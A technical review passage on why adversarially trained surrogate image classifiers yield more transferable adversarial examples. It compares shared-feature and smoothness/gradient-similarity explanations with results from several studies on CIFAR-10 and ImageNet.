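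Their remedy is to compute CKA on altered images. As in the February experiment, they change a random photograph until one network's representation of it matches that of another photograph. If the tail-detecting network is used, a photograph of a toucan acquires a cat's tail but no ears, and the ear-detecting network doesn't respond. Among nine ImageNet architectures, average similarity was 0.67 on normal photographs and much lower on altered ones. Similarity between architectures increased as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues also found that robust networks overlap asymmetrically with ordinary ones. This agrees with the February results but isn't independent confirmation, since Springer and Kenyon are among the four authors.

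One of Jones's claims is hard to reconcile with the shared-features explanation. He writes that as a network becomes more robust, it becomes more similar to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other network is. If this holds for ordinary networks and at large budgets, strongly robust networks should share the most with ordinary targets and therefore make the best surrogates. In the ImageNet study, they are not the best surrogates. In the February experiment, which used the same kind of altered images, the overlap peaked at a small budget.

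*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) independently retested the idea using four similarity measures and networks trained on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. On altered images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets. On normal photographs, it rose clearly only for full ImageNet, and for the other two datasets only one of the four measures showed a significant trend. The networks' predictions on normal photographs agreed less as robustness increased. This drop seems to come from the final layer, which turns features into class scores. When Klabunde and colleagues retrained only that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks, the predictions agreed more than those of the original robust networks or ordinary ones.

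These results support a limited version of the claim that robust networks resemble one another. They don't show whether slightly robust surrogates resemble ordinary targets, because Klabunde and colleagues compared only networks with the same training budget. Their smallest nonzero budget was also 0.25, which on ImageNet is already above the best value for attacking convolutional targets.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They developed the same altered-image index at about the same time as Jones and colleagues, to measure whether two networks are insensitive to the same changes. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks scored high with one another even when their architectures differed. Two residual networks also scored high when both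 had ordinary training, but the score dropped when only one was adversarially trained. If anything, this counts against a close resemblance between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the experiment compared only two kinds of training and did not look for a peak at small budgets.

### Gradients that resemble objects

If adversarial training shifts a network from relying on fragments towards relying on whole objects, the shift should be visible in its gradients. An ordinary network's gradient with respect to the image looks like noise to a person, while a robust network's gradient often follows the object's outlines. Researchers call gradients of the second kind perceptually aligned.

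*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) reports perceptually aligned gradients in networks with little robustness. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with an L∞ budget of 1/255 matched an ordinary network's 91% accuracy but was only 4.5% accurate under an attack of 8/255. Its gradients still aligned with visible features of the image. Large perturbations of 32/255 often made a picture of one animal look like another, such as a cat like a dog, while the same attack on an ordinary network produced noise.

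Its features also seemed to carry over better to new data. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits:

| Training budget (L∞) | Accuracy on handwritten digits (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 |
| 1/255 | 76.0 |
| 2/255 | 75.7 |
| 4/255 | 77.3 |
| 8/255 | 69.3 |

Accuracy rises and falls much as transfer success does, as expected if modest budgets favour generally useful features. However, networks trained with weak random noise reached 74.7%, so most of this gain did not require adversarial training.

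The judgement about gradients was based on visual inspection, and a budget of 1/255 is larger than it sounds. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.22, about three and a half times the budget that worked best for transfer in the February paper.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured alignment instead of judging it by eye. They computed how similar a classifier's gradient looked to the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change a picture to make it more realistic. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose gradually with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. They describe the gradients of weakly robust networks as not aligned, which seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, though a budget of 1/255 may already fall in the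 intermediate range.

Their explanation partly resembles that of Springer and colleagues. Realistic images make up a thin region in the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to a realistic image can turn it into another image in this region, or move it outside the region and produce something no camera would record. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that leave the region, while their sensitivity to changes within it stayed about the same. With further increases, they also became less sensitive to changes within the region, and their accuracy fell steeply. So moderate robust training removes mostly meaningless responses, but too much also removes useful ones.

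However, alignment peaks at a higher level of robustness than transfer does. For full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used the public networks of Salman and colleagues, the same collection that supplied the surrogates for the transfer study. Alignment rose with robustness in those networks and declined only in networks that Srinivas and colleagues had trained to be excessively robust on smaller images. Transfer to convolutional targets is already falling past a budget of 0.1. Gradients that look like objects therefore can't be what makes a good surrogate, even if they show that adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

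### The circularity problem

The most direct evidence for the explanation is still the representation-transfer test, which is itself a transfer attack. It uses the same surrogates, the same attack budget and nearly the same search as the targeted attacks. The main difference is that its search matches a representation, while theirs raises a class score. Anything that helps perturbations transfer will therefore probably also raise the cosine similarity the test measures, whether or not shared features are involved. The test does show that perturbations made with slightly robust surrogates change many of the target's features, not just a few vulnerable ones, but why they do so is still unexplained.

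Smoothness is the obvious alternative explanation. A surrogate is smooth if its loss gradient changes little as the image changes. If two surrogates use the same features but one is much less smooth, an attack on the rougher one will use part of its limited perturbation to follow local variations in the loss that exist only in that network. An attack on the smoother one wastes less of the perturbation, so its examples would transfer better to the target even though the features are identical. Zhang and colleagues explain transfer through smoothness together with gradient similarity, which is how closely the surrogate's gradients point in the same direction as the target's.

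The cap of 16/255 is also a problem at large budgets, because the study doesn't report how closely the perturbed images matched their references in the surrogate. If very robust surrogates resisted the perturbation, the low cosines at budgets of 3 and 5 could come from failed matches. The February experiment had no cap and still found a fall on CIFAR-10, so failed matches are unlikely to be the full explanation.

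Smoothness alone doesn't explain all the results either. It is a property of the surrogate, so if only smoothness mattered, the same surrogate should be best for every target. But the best budget differs between convolutional and transformer targets, so the relation between surrogate and target must also matter. Shared features are one such relation and gradient similarity is another, and the two may overlap, since networks that use the same features should often have similar gradients. Training methods also may not separate smoothness from features cleanly. Srinivas and colleagues found the same rise and fall in alignment without adversarial training, when they penalised large gradients or averaged the network's output over random noise.

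A non-circular test would have to use images that nobody had optimised on either network. Normal photographs qualify, but ears and tails occur together in them, which is the problem Jones and colleagues identified. It would be better to use photographs that a person or a separate image generator had edited one pattern at a time, for example by smoothing away the texture of a dog's nose and leaving the rest of the dog unchanged. Using surrogates with training budgets from 0 to 5 and ordinary targets, the researcher would then check whether the edits that change the surrogate's representation also change the target's. If the explanation is right, this agreement should peak at about the same budget as transfer, and it should predict which targets a surrogate fools, even among surrogates of equal smoothness.

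Nobody seems to have run such a test. Klabunde and colleagues came closest. They used unaltered photographs and the same public collection of ImageNet networks, but they never compared a slightly robust network with an ordinary one. That comparison on unaltered photographs would be a useful start, and it would require no new training because the weights are public.

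## The explanation from smoothness and gradient similarity

A surrogate could also improve without sharing any more features with its targets. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect through two properties of the surrogate's loss gradient: its smoothness and its similarity to the gradients of ordinary target models. Adversarial training increases smoothness, which helps adversarial examples transfer, but reduces gradient similarity, which hinders transfer. As the training budget grows from zero, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling slowly. Transfer success therefore rises while smoothness is improving quickly and drops once smoothness levels off.

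Gradient similarity measures how well the surrogate's gradient approximates the target's at the original image, and smoothness determines how far from that image the initial gradient direction stays roughly right.

### Defining the two quantities

Let ℓ_F(x, y) be the loss of model F on image x with true label y. The Hessian of this loss, ∇ₓ²ℓ_F, is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the colour values. Its largest eigenvalue, σ(∇ₓ²ℓ_F), is the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends most sharply. Zhang and colleagues define the smoothness of F as the average of this curvature over the data:

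σ_F = E[ σ(∇ₓ²ℓ_F(x, y)) ]

A smaller σ_F means a smoother model. Their theory also needs the largest curvature at any image, written K_F here.

For a surrogate F and a target G, gradient similarity at an image is the cosine between the two loss gradients:

S(x, y) = ∇ₓℓ_F(x, y) · ∇ₓℓ_G(x, y) / ( ‖∇ₓℓ_F(x, y)‖ ‖∇ₓℓ_G(x, y)‖ )

The experiments use the average gradient similarity over images, and the theory uses the lowest value, S_min. For an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the average is 0.141, corresponding to an angle of about 82 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 colour values typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The two networks' gradients are therefore much more similar than chance would produce, but still nearly perpendicular.

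### The lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues introduced these two quantities in *TRS* (2021), where they proved upper and lower bounds on the probability that an adversarial example transfers. They were working on defence and wanted groups of networks that do not share adversarial examples. They measured smoothness by a single constant β for the whole input space, such that the gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. Zhang and colleagues replaced β with the curvature at the data, which is easier to measure, and looked only at what the attacker can change.

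In their version, the attack is untargeted and ε is the attack budget in the L2 norm. The probability that an example transfers is at least

(1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

where

c_F = min over (x, y) of [ min over y′ ≠ y of ℓ_F(x + δ, y′) − ℓ_F(x, y) − K_F ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ₓℓ_F(x, y)‖

c_G = max over (x, y) of [ min over y′ ≠ y of ℓ_G(x + δ, y′) − ℓ_G(x, y) + K_G ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ₓℓ_G(x, y)‖

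Here α is the maximum allowed probability that the surrogate withstands its own adversarial example, and γ_F and γ_G are the two models' error rates on clean images. The surrogate's curvature K_F appears only in c_F, with a minus sign, so a smoother surrogate has a larger c_F and a higher bound if nothing else changes. A higher cosine also raises the bound. The attacker cannot control c_G, which depends on the target.

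The proof has four steps:

1. A transfer requires both models to classify the clean image correctly and both to misclassify the altered one. The chance that this fails is at most the sum of four separate chances. Three of them are γ_F, γ_G and α, and the fourth is the chance that the target withstands the example.
2. If the example fools the surrogate, a Taylor expansion of the loss shows that the perturbation has moved at least c_F along the direction of the surrogate's gradient. Curvature makes this distance less certain, so K_F lowers c_F.
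3. A perturbation of length ε or less that moves some distance along one direction moves almost as far along a similar direction. The loss is at most ε√(2 − 2S_min), where the square root is the distance between two unit vectors with cosine S_min.
4. If the perturbation moves at least c_G along the direction of the target's gradient, it fools the target.

Yuhang Zhou found an error in the original proof, and the formula above comes from the corrected version. The corrected proof still seems to have a gap, because the Taylor expansion needs the curvature at points between the image and the altered image, but K_F covers only images from the data distribution. Yang and colleagues' constant β avoids this problem because it covers every input.

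### Trying the bound with numbers

The bound gives no useful guarantee for realistic networks. A perturbation of length ε can't move further than ε in any direction, so c_F is at most ε. Zhang and colleagues argue that c_G is small, so we can treat it as zero. If c_F equals ε, the attack always fools the surrogate, and neither model makes mistakes on clean images, the bound simplifies to 1 − √(2 − 2S_min). Any other choice of c_F, α or the error rates lowers it.

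| Lowest cosine | Lower bound on transfer, at best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.219 | −0.25 |
| 0.141 | −0.31 |

A probability can't be negative, so the bound is informative only if the cosine exceeds 0.5 at every image. The cosine averages 0.141 between the ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and 0.219 between VGG-16 and the best-aligned of all the surrogates that Zhang and colleagues compared. The lowest cosine over all images must be lower still. If the surrogate has a 5% chance of withstanding the attack, each model has 5% clean error and c_F is zero, a cosine of 0.141 gives a bound of about −1.4. In the experiments, untargeted attacks from the ordinary ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 on 42.3% of images with an attack budget of 4/255 and on 90.6% with 16/255.

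c_G is unlikely to be negative enough to make the bound useful, because it is a maximum over images and a single image can make it large. On an image that the target classifies with near certainty, both the loss and the gradient are close to zero, so the formula divides the largest curvature anywhere by a very small number. The result could easily exceed ε, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

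The theorem is also weaker support for smoothness than it first appears. The length of the surrogate's gradient is in the denominator of c_F, and adversarial training changes that length as well as the curvature. Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on targeted transfer:

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² ]

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, B is a limit on the length of their gradients, S_max is the highest cosine, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class on a clean image. The bound holds only for attack budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. When both models become smoother, β shrinks and this upper bound falls. Smoothness therefore raises the lower bound on transfer and lowers the upper bound, so by itself it does not imply more transfer. Yang and colleagues reached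 nearly the opposite practical conclusion to Zhang and colleagues, and trained groups of networks to be smooth with dissimilar gradients so that adversarial examples would not transfer between them.

In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) raise a similar doubt about many researchers' belief that an adversarial example transfers better if the loss is flat around it. They call this belief questionable because nobody had properly established the theoretical connection. It concerns the loss around the finished adversarial example, not the surrogate's curvature at clean images.

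Zhang and colleagues present the trade-off as a conjecture that the theorem inspired. The evidence for it has to come from measurements.

### Why adversarial training makes a model smoother

They do derive one half of the trade-off. Write r for the training budget in the L2 norm. The loss that adversarial training minimises is the ordinary loss plus a gap:

ℓ(x) + [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ]

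The gap is large if the loss can rise steeply near the image. With g for the gradient and H for the Hessian at x, a second-order expansion gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Zhang and colleagues assume that x is a local minimum of the loss, so g = 0. The worst perturbation then points in the direction of greatest curvature, and the gap is ½σ(H)r². Adversarial training would therefore penalise curvature, and doubling the training budget would make the penalty four times as strong.

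The assumption that images are local minima of the loss is hard to accept. If it were true, no small change to an image could make the model more confident in the true class. The gradient at the image would also be zero and have no direction, so the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's would be undefined. The assumption used for the smoothness factor therefore conflicts with the gradient similarity factor, which requires nonzero gradients at the same images.

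If g is not zero, the worst small perturbation points almost exactly along the gradient. With u = g/‖g‖, the gap is then roughly

r‖g‖ + ½ r² uᵀHu

For a small enough training budget, the first term is the larger one. Adversarial training then mainly penalises the length of the gradient, and the penalty grows in proportion to the budget, not its square. (With an L∞ budget, the first term is r times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.)

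A simple two-class model shows when the curvature term becomes larger than the gradient term. Suppose the model's score for the true class exceeds the other score by m = w · x + b. The model gives the true class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is −log p. The gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖ and the curvature is p(1 − p)‖w‖², so the two terms are equal when the training budget r is 2/(p‖w‖). If the model is 99% sure of the right answer, m is 4.6 and the decision boundary is 4.6/‖w‖ away. The gradient term is larger until the budget reaches 44% of that distance. In a real network, the scores are not linear in the input, so the curvature term could become larger at a smaller budget.

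The conclusion that adversarial training makes models smoother probably still holds after the correction. In this example, shrinking ‖w‖ reduces both the gradient and the curvature. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly elsewhere in the paper, approximating second derivatives by products of first derivatives to find that σ(H) is at most about ‖g‖². But the correction removes the quadratic dependence on the training budget, and it suggests that, at small budgets, adversarial training has much the same effect as penalising the gradient directly.

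The curvature in this example contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Two models whose scores differ only by a constant can therefore have different σ_F, so part of any measured difference in smoothness may reflect confidence.

### The measured curves

To measure both quantities, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with L2 training budgets from 0.01 to 1. They also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks for 50 epochs on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets from 0.05 to 5. They ran each setting with three random seeds and compared the surrogates with four ordinary target architectures per dataset.

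The curves are consistent with this explanation. On both datasets, average curvature drops steeply over the smallest training budgets and then flattens out, with very little variation between seeds. Gradient similarity with every target declines gradually as the budget grows. At small budgets the decline is barely visible. The gradients of a ResNet-18 trained with a budget of 0.01 have an average cosine similarity of 0.139 with those of the ordinary VGG-16, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary ResNet-18.

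This makes the trade-off plausible but is only a weak test of it. If one helpful factor improves and levels off while another keeps getting worse, success will usually rise and then fall, and the position of the peak depends on how much weight each factor has. Zhang and colleagues found that the peak moves with the dataset and the attack budget, and inferred that the weights vary too. Because the theory gives no way to calculate the weights in advance, it could fit a peak almost anywhere.

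### How well the two factors predict success

Zhang and colleagues also correlated the surrogates' transfer success with smoothness and with gradient similarity, for each target and each of three attack budgets, and then fitted a linear regression on both factors together. The following percentages show how much of the variation in success each factor alone and both together account for when VGG-16 is the target. The single-factor percentages are the squares of the reported correlations.

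| Dataset and attack budget | Similarity alone | Smoothness alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 85 | 38 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77 | 49 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 67 | 60 | 89 |
| ImageNette, 4/255 | 75 | 17 | 85 |
| ImageNette, 8/255 | 69 | 22 | 84 |
| ImageNette, 16/255 | 58 | 27 | 78 |

Smoothness and gradient similarity together account for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success across all eight combinations of dataset and target. Adding clean accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate raises this share by at most 5 percentage points.

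Similarity is the stronger predictor in 22 of the 24 cases, but smoothness becomes more important as the attack budget grows. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, adding smoothness to similarity raises the explained share by 6 points at 4/255 and by 23 points at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues expected roughly this, because the initial direction is enough for a tiny perturbation but must stay right over a longer distance for a large one. The pattern is clear for every target on CIFAR-10 but weaker on ImageNette, where the correlation with similarity for DenseNet-121 hardly changes, from 0.859 to 0.853.

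These figures are high for a regression that uses only two numbers per surrogate. But they don't directly explain why success rises and then falls with the training budget, because the regression apparently pools surrogates from all the training methods in the paper. Some of those methods drastically reduce both similarity and success, and a few such groups can produce a strong correlation even if the two factors predict success poorly among the adversarially trained surrogates. A regression on the adversarially trained surrogates alone would be more relevant. The fit was also measured on the same data used to set the coefficients, so it doesn't show how well the factors would predict success for a new surrogate.

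The weak results for clean accuracy and success on the surrogate need the same caution. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept both at acceptable levels, and a factor that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Success on the surrogate can presumably matter a great deal when the surrogate resists the attack made on it, like the one Mądry and colleagues used.

### The distribution-shift hypothesis

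In slides for a talk on the paper, Zhang and colleagues admit that the fall in gradient similarity "cannot be well-explained theoretically", and they offer a hypothesis rather than a derivation.

Like Srinivas and colleagues' explanation of aligned gradients, this one assumes that natural images occupy a thin region of pixel space, called a manifold, which adversarial examples can leave. Adversarial training therefore trains the surrogate on a different distribution of images from the target's, and a larger training budget lets the training examples move further from the manifold. The surrogate may then also fit natural images less well. If the target was trained on distribution D, a surrogate trained on a sufficiently different distribution D′ is likely to have lower average gradient similarity to the target than a surrogate also trained on D.

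Zhang and colleagues tested this with four common ways of changing the training data:

- Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match.
- Cutout blanks out a random region of the image and leaves the label alone.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone but moves some of the label's probability to the other classes.

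Surrogates were trained at five strengths of each method. On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 against an ordinary VGG-16 gave these results. The cosine similarities come from one setting of each method.

| Training of the surrogate | Average cosine with target | Success (%), weakest setting | Success (%), strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9 | 53.1 |
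| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 37.6 | 15.7 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1 | 27.6 |

All four methods reduce the cosine, and three of them reduce it by two-thirds or more. Transfer success generally falls too, although the strongest CutMix surrogate classifies clean test images better than the ordinary one (95.9% against 94.4%). Label smoothing makes the surrogate smoother at every strength on both datasets, but its examples still transfer much worse. Smoothness evidently can't compensate for such a large loss of similarity.

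The hypothesis implies that much of the similarity should return if the target's training data changes in the same way as the surrogate's. This happens with Mixup, where the surrogate's cosine similarity rises from 0.035 with an ordinary VGG-16 to 0.160 with one also trained with Mixup. With label smoothing, it instead falls from 0.047 with the ordinary target to 0.022 with the label-smoothed one. That is still slightly above the 0.014 between an ordinary surrogate and the label-smoothed target, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but a shared distribution isn't enough to align two networks.

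The augmentation results show that changing the training data can make a surrogate's gradients less similar to a target's. They are much weaker evidence that this happens in adversarial training, which changes the images but not the labels. Cutout is the only one of the four augmentation methods that also leaves the labels unchanged, and it does the least harm. On ImageNette, its similarity is about the same as that of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ImageNette networks had already learned the missing parts of the images during pretraining and did not forget them. But the adversarially trained ImageNette surrogates had the same pretraining, and their similarity still fell. Blanking out part of an image must therefore differ from perturbing it adversarially in some way that the general idea of a distribution shift does not capture.

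The methods that change labels may also alter the gradient by a more direct route. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is

Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

where zᵢ is the score for class i and pᵢ its probability. An ordinary network usually gives most of the leftover probability to one or two plausible wrong classes, so the gradient points towards those. Label smoothing trains the network to spread it evenly, so the gradient points towards a mixture of all nine wrong classes. Two networks with identical features could therefore have quite different gradients, without any image having left the manifold.

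### Comparison with the shared-features account

This account and that of Springer and colleagues make the same predictions for most of the evidence. Both predict that transfer success rises and then falls as the training budget grows, and that the surrogate's gradients diverge from the target's at large budgets. The gradients diverge because a network that no longer responds to a fragile pattern has no gradient along it, while an ordinary target still does. Saying that the surrogate has lost features the target uses may even describe the same change as saying that it learned from shifted data.

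They also agree on the attack budget. The table gives the success rates (%) of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, first for an ordinary surrogate, then for an adversarially trained one with almost the same clean accuracy (94.4% and 94.3%).

| Target | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.3 → 59.0 | 79.9 → 87.8 |
| VGG-16 | 42.3 → 50.3 | 71.4 → 82.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 53.6 → 53.3 | 80.1 → 84.7 |
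| DenseNet-121 | 70.7 → 65.3 | 93.0 → 92.2 |

For all four targets, the adversarially trained surrogate compares better at the larger attack budget, although several of the differences are within the variation between seeds. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning predicts this, since smoothness matters more over longer distances. But more robust features also take a larger perturbation to change, so an attack that relies on them should also benefit from a larger budget.

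The two accounts differ on why success rises at small training budgets. Springer and colleagues attribute the rise to greater overlap with the target. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to smoothness and find that similarity to the target is already falling at these budgets. Suppose the target's gradient combines 100 unrelated features of equal strength. An ordinary surrogate that also uses 100 features, 14 of them shared with the target, has a cosine of 0.14 with it. If a slightly robust surrogate used only 25 features, all shared with the target, the cosine would be 0.5. In this simplified example, greater overlap should raise gradient similarity a lot, but the measurements show no such rise.

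That counts against the simplest version of the shared-features account, but the account could still be right. Small perturbations barely change a sturdy feature, so it contributes little to the target's gradient. If the 25 shared features were a tenth as strong as the others in the target's gradient, the cosine would be only 0.06. The networks could then share many features that barely affect the gradient at the original image, and the overlap would show up only after a larger perturbation, as in the representation-transfer test.

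Smoothing a surrogate without retraining it would separate the two more cleanly. An attacker can average an ordinary network's gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image. This smooths the loss the attacker follows without changing the network's features. If smoothness explains the rise, this should recover most of the benefit of slight robustness. Springer and colleagues' attack already did some of this through its random transformations and gradient smoothing. Their slightly robust surrogate still beat the ordinary one by a wide margin, so either that much averaging smooths the loss far less than adversarial training does, or the surrogate's features had changed in a way that helped.

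## How the best training budget varies

The peak near 0.1 comes from one surrogate architecture, one dataset and one loss function. Springer and colleagues suggested only that a single training budget is best for attacking convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability From Surrogate Training* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), another version of the study behind the smoothness explanation, reports that the best budget differs between datasets and between attack budgets. The two claims are compatible, because the best budget can be steady across one group of targets and still change with the dataset or attack budget.

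### Target architecture

Springer and colleagues tested the same surrogates and attack on four transformers (ViT, LeViT, CCT and CLIP). With the logit loss, examples from the ordinary surrogate almost never worked, succeeding on 3.9% of images against ViT and 0.4% against CLIP. A training budget of 0.1 raised these rates to 33.4% and 11.2%, and a budget of 1 raised them to 36.0% and 26.7%. On the convolutional targets, raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points on average.

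With 1,000 images, ViT's gain of 2.6 points between the two budgets could easily be chance. CLIP's gain of 15.5 points could not.

The representation-transfer test gives a finer picture because it covers all ten budgets. These are the mean cosines for the two groups of targets:

| Training budget (L2) | Eight convolutional targets | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.174 |
| 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.197 |
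| 0.03 | 0.461 | 0.216 |
| 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 0.539 | 0.287 |
| 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.523 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.496 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.369 | 0.204 |

Both curves are fairly flat at the top. The convolutional mean falls by less than 0.02 between budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, and the transformer mean barely changes between 0.25 and 1. Targeted attacks on transformers also work best with budgets of roughly 0.5 to 1.

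Whether the target is a transformer may not be what matters, though. The next table sorts ten targets by how often the ordinary surrogate fooled them with the logit loss. The other columns show the percentage-point change in targeted success when the surrogate's training budget increases from 0.1 to 1.

| Target model | Success from ordinary surrogate (%) | Change, logit loss | Change, Poincaré distance with triplet term | Change, cross-entropy |
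|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.4 | +15.5 | +9.1 | +17.5 |
| ViT | 3.9 | +2.6 | +10.6 | +21.3 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | −5.0 | +7.2 | +20.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | −5.3 | +0.7 | +14.6 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6 | −15.3 | −0.1 | +15.8 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | −16.4 | −3.5 | +9.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 43.6 | −18.1 | −7.0 | +7.4 |
| Xception | 45.9 | −21.1 | −10.6 | +6.4 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | −23.3 | −19.3 | −4.7 |
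| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | −17.0 | −15.8 | −8.9 |

Under the logit loss, the changes follow the order of the targets, except for DenseNet121. The other two losses give nearly the same ordering. ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2 are convolutional, but they fall between the transformers and the other convolutional networks. Targets that have less in common with an ordinary ResNet-50 seem to need a more robust surrogate, whatever their architecture.

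Part of the pattern could be a floor effect, since a success rate that is already low at 0.1 can't fall much further. But that can't explain the gains, and the success rate against ResNet50V2 was 64.5% at 0.1, which left plenty of room to fall. CLIP also differs from the other targets in its training data and objective, so its large shift can't be confidently attributed to architecture.

### Attack loss

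The same table shows that the loss function affects which budget works better. With the logit loss, a budget of 0.1 beats a budget of 1 on all eight convolutional targets, but with cross-entropy, 1 beats 0.1 on six of them, all except NASNetLarge and DenseNet121. The surrogates, images and targets are the same in both cases. If success has a single peak, then for those six targets it lies above 0.1 under cross-entropy and below 1 under the logit loss.

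The ranking of the losses also changes with the training budget. At a budget of 0.1, the logit loss beats cross-entropy by 19 points on average over the convolutional targets. At a budget of 1, cross-entropy is ahead, with 61.2% against 57.4%. Cross-entropy on the surrogate with a budget of 1 also gives the highest rate for ResNet50V2 in the comparison, 66.6%.

The reason may be that cross-entropy stops providing a useful gradient once the surrogate is confident in the chosen class, which is the reason Zhao and colleagues gave for preferring the logit loss. A more robust surrogate needs a larger perturbation before it becomes confident, so the gradient should stay useful for longer. Measuring the surrogate's confidence during the attack would test this explanation, but Springer and colleagues don't report it. Whatever the reason, a researcher who repeated their sweep with plain cross-entropy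 would probably conclude that the best budget is well above 0.1.

### Target robustness

Against adversarially trained targets, transfer success does not seem to fall at large surrogate training budgets. Springer and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3. Their attack budget of 16/255 allowed perturbations about eight times as large, in the L2 norm, as those the targets had trained on, yet examples from the ordinary surrogate still failed to transfer. Success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust, and they describe no decline at larger budgets.

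Even slight robustness in the target makes a difference. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG-16 targets that had been through adversarial training with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. They crafted the examples on an ordinary ResNet-18 and on a ResNet-18 with the same kind of training as the target. The success rates in percent were:

| Target's training budget (L2) | Untargeted, ordinary surrogate | Untargeted, matched surrogate | Targeted, ordinary surrogate | Targeted, matched surrogate |
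|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.3 | 77.0 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| 0.05 | 22.5 | 69.6 | 4.8 | 35.5 |

The ordinary surrogate's success rate falls by more than half from the first target to the second, while the matched surrogate's falls by only about 7 points. An ordinary surrogate can therefore perform reasonably well against one target and very poorly against another whose training differs only slightly. The experiment does not locate a peak, because it has only two surrogates for each target.

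Gradient similarity follows the same pattern. When the target is an ordinary VGG-16, adversarial training slightly lowers the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and the target's. When the target is an adversarially trained VGG-16, the average rises from 0.131 for the ordinary surrogate to 0.178 for the adversarially trained one. In that case, smoothness and similarity improve together, at least at small budgets, so the trade-off between them that Zhang and colleagues describe no longer applies.

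More recent work on larger systems is consistent with this. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about images. At an attack budget of 16/255, examples crafted on one robust image encoder transferred better to other robust encoders than examples crafted on an ordinary CLIP encoder, which transferred weakly. The researchers treat results at this budget as secondary evidence because perturbations this large damage images in general.

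### Dataset and image size

Springer and colleagues repeated many of their experiments on CIFAR-10 and found the same rise and fall, in a weaker form. The mean cosines from the representation-transfer test were:

| Training budget (L2) | Eight convolutional targets | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.647 | 0.269 | 0.768 |
| 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| 0.03 | 0.687 | 0.375 | 0.773 |
| 0.05 | 0.685 | 0.370 | 0.772 |
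| 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.772 |
| 0.25 | 0.629 | 0.295 | 0.767 |
| 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.211 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.134 | 0.755 |

On CIFAR-10, all ten targets peak at a budget of 0.03 or 0.05. The best mean cosine for the convolutional targets is 0.04 above the ordinary surrogate's, compared with 0.14 on ImageNet. Adversarial training also starts to do harm at much smaller budgets than on ImageNet. A budget of 0.25 is close to the best on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it is worse than ordinary training for the average convolutional target. At a budget of 1, all ten CIFAR-10 targets have lower cosines than with the ordinary surrogate, while all twelve ImageNet targets still have higher ones.

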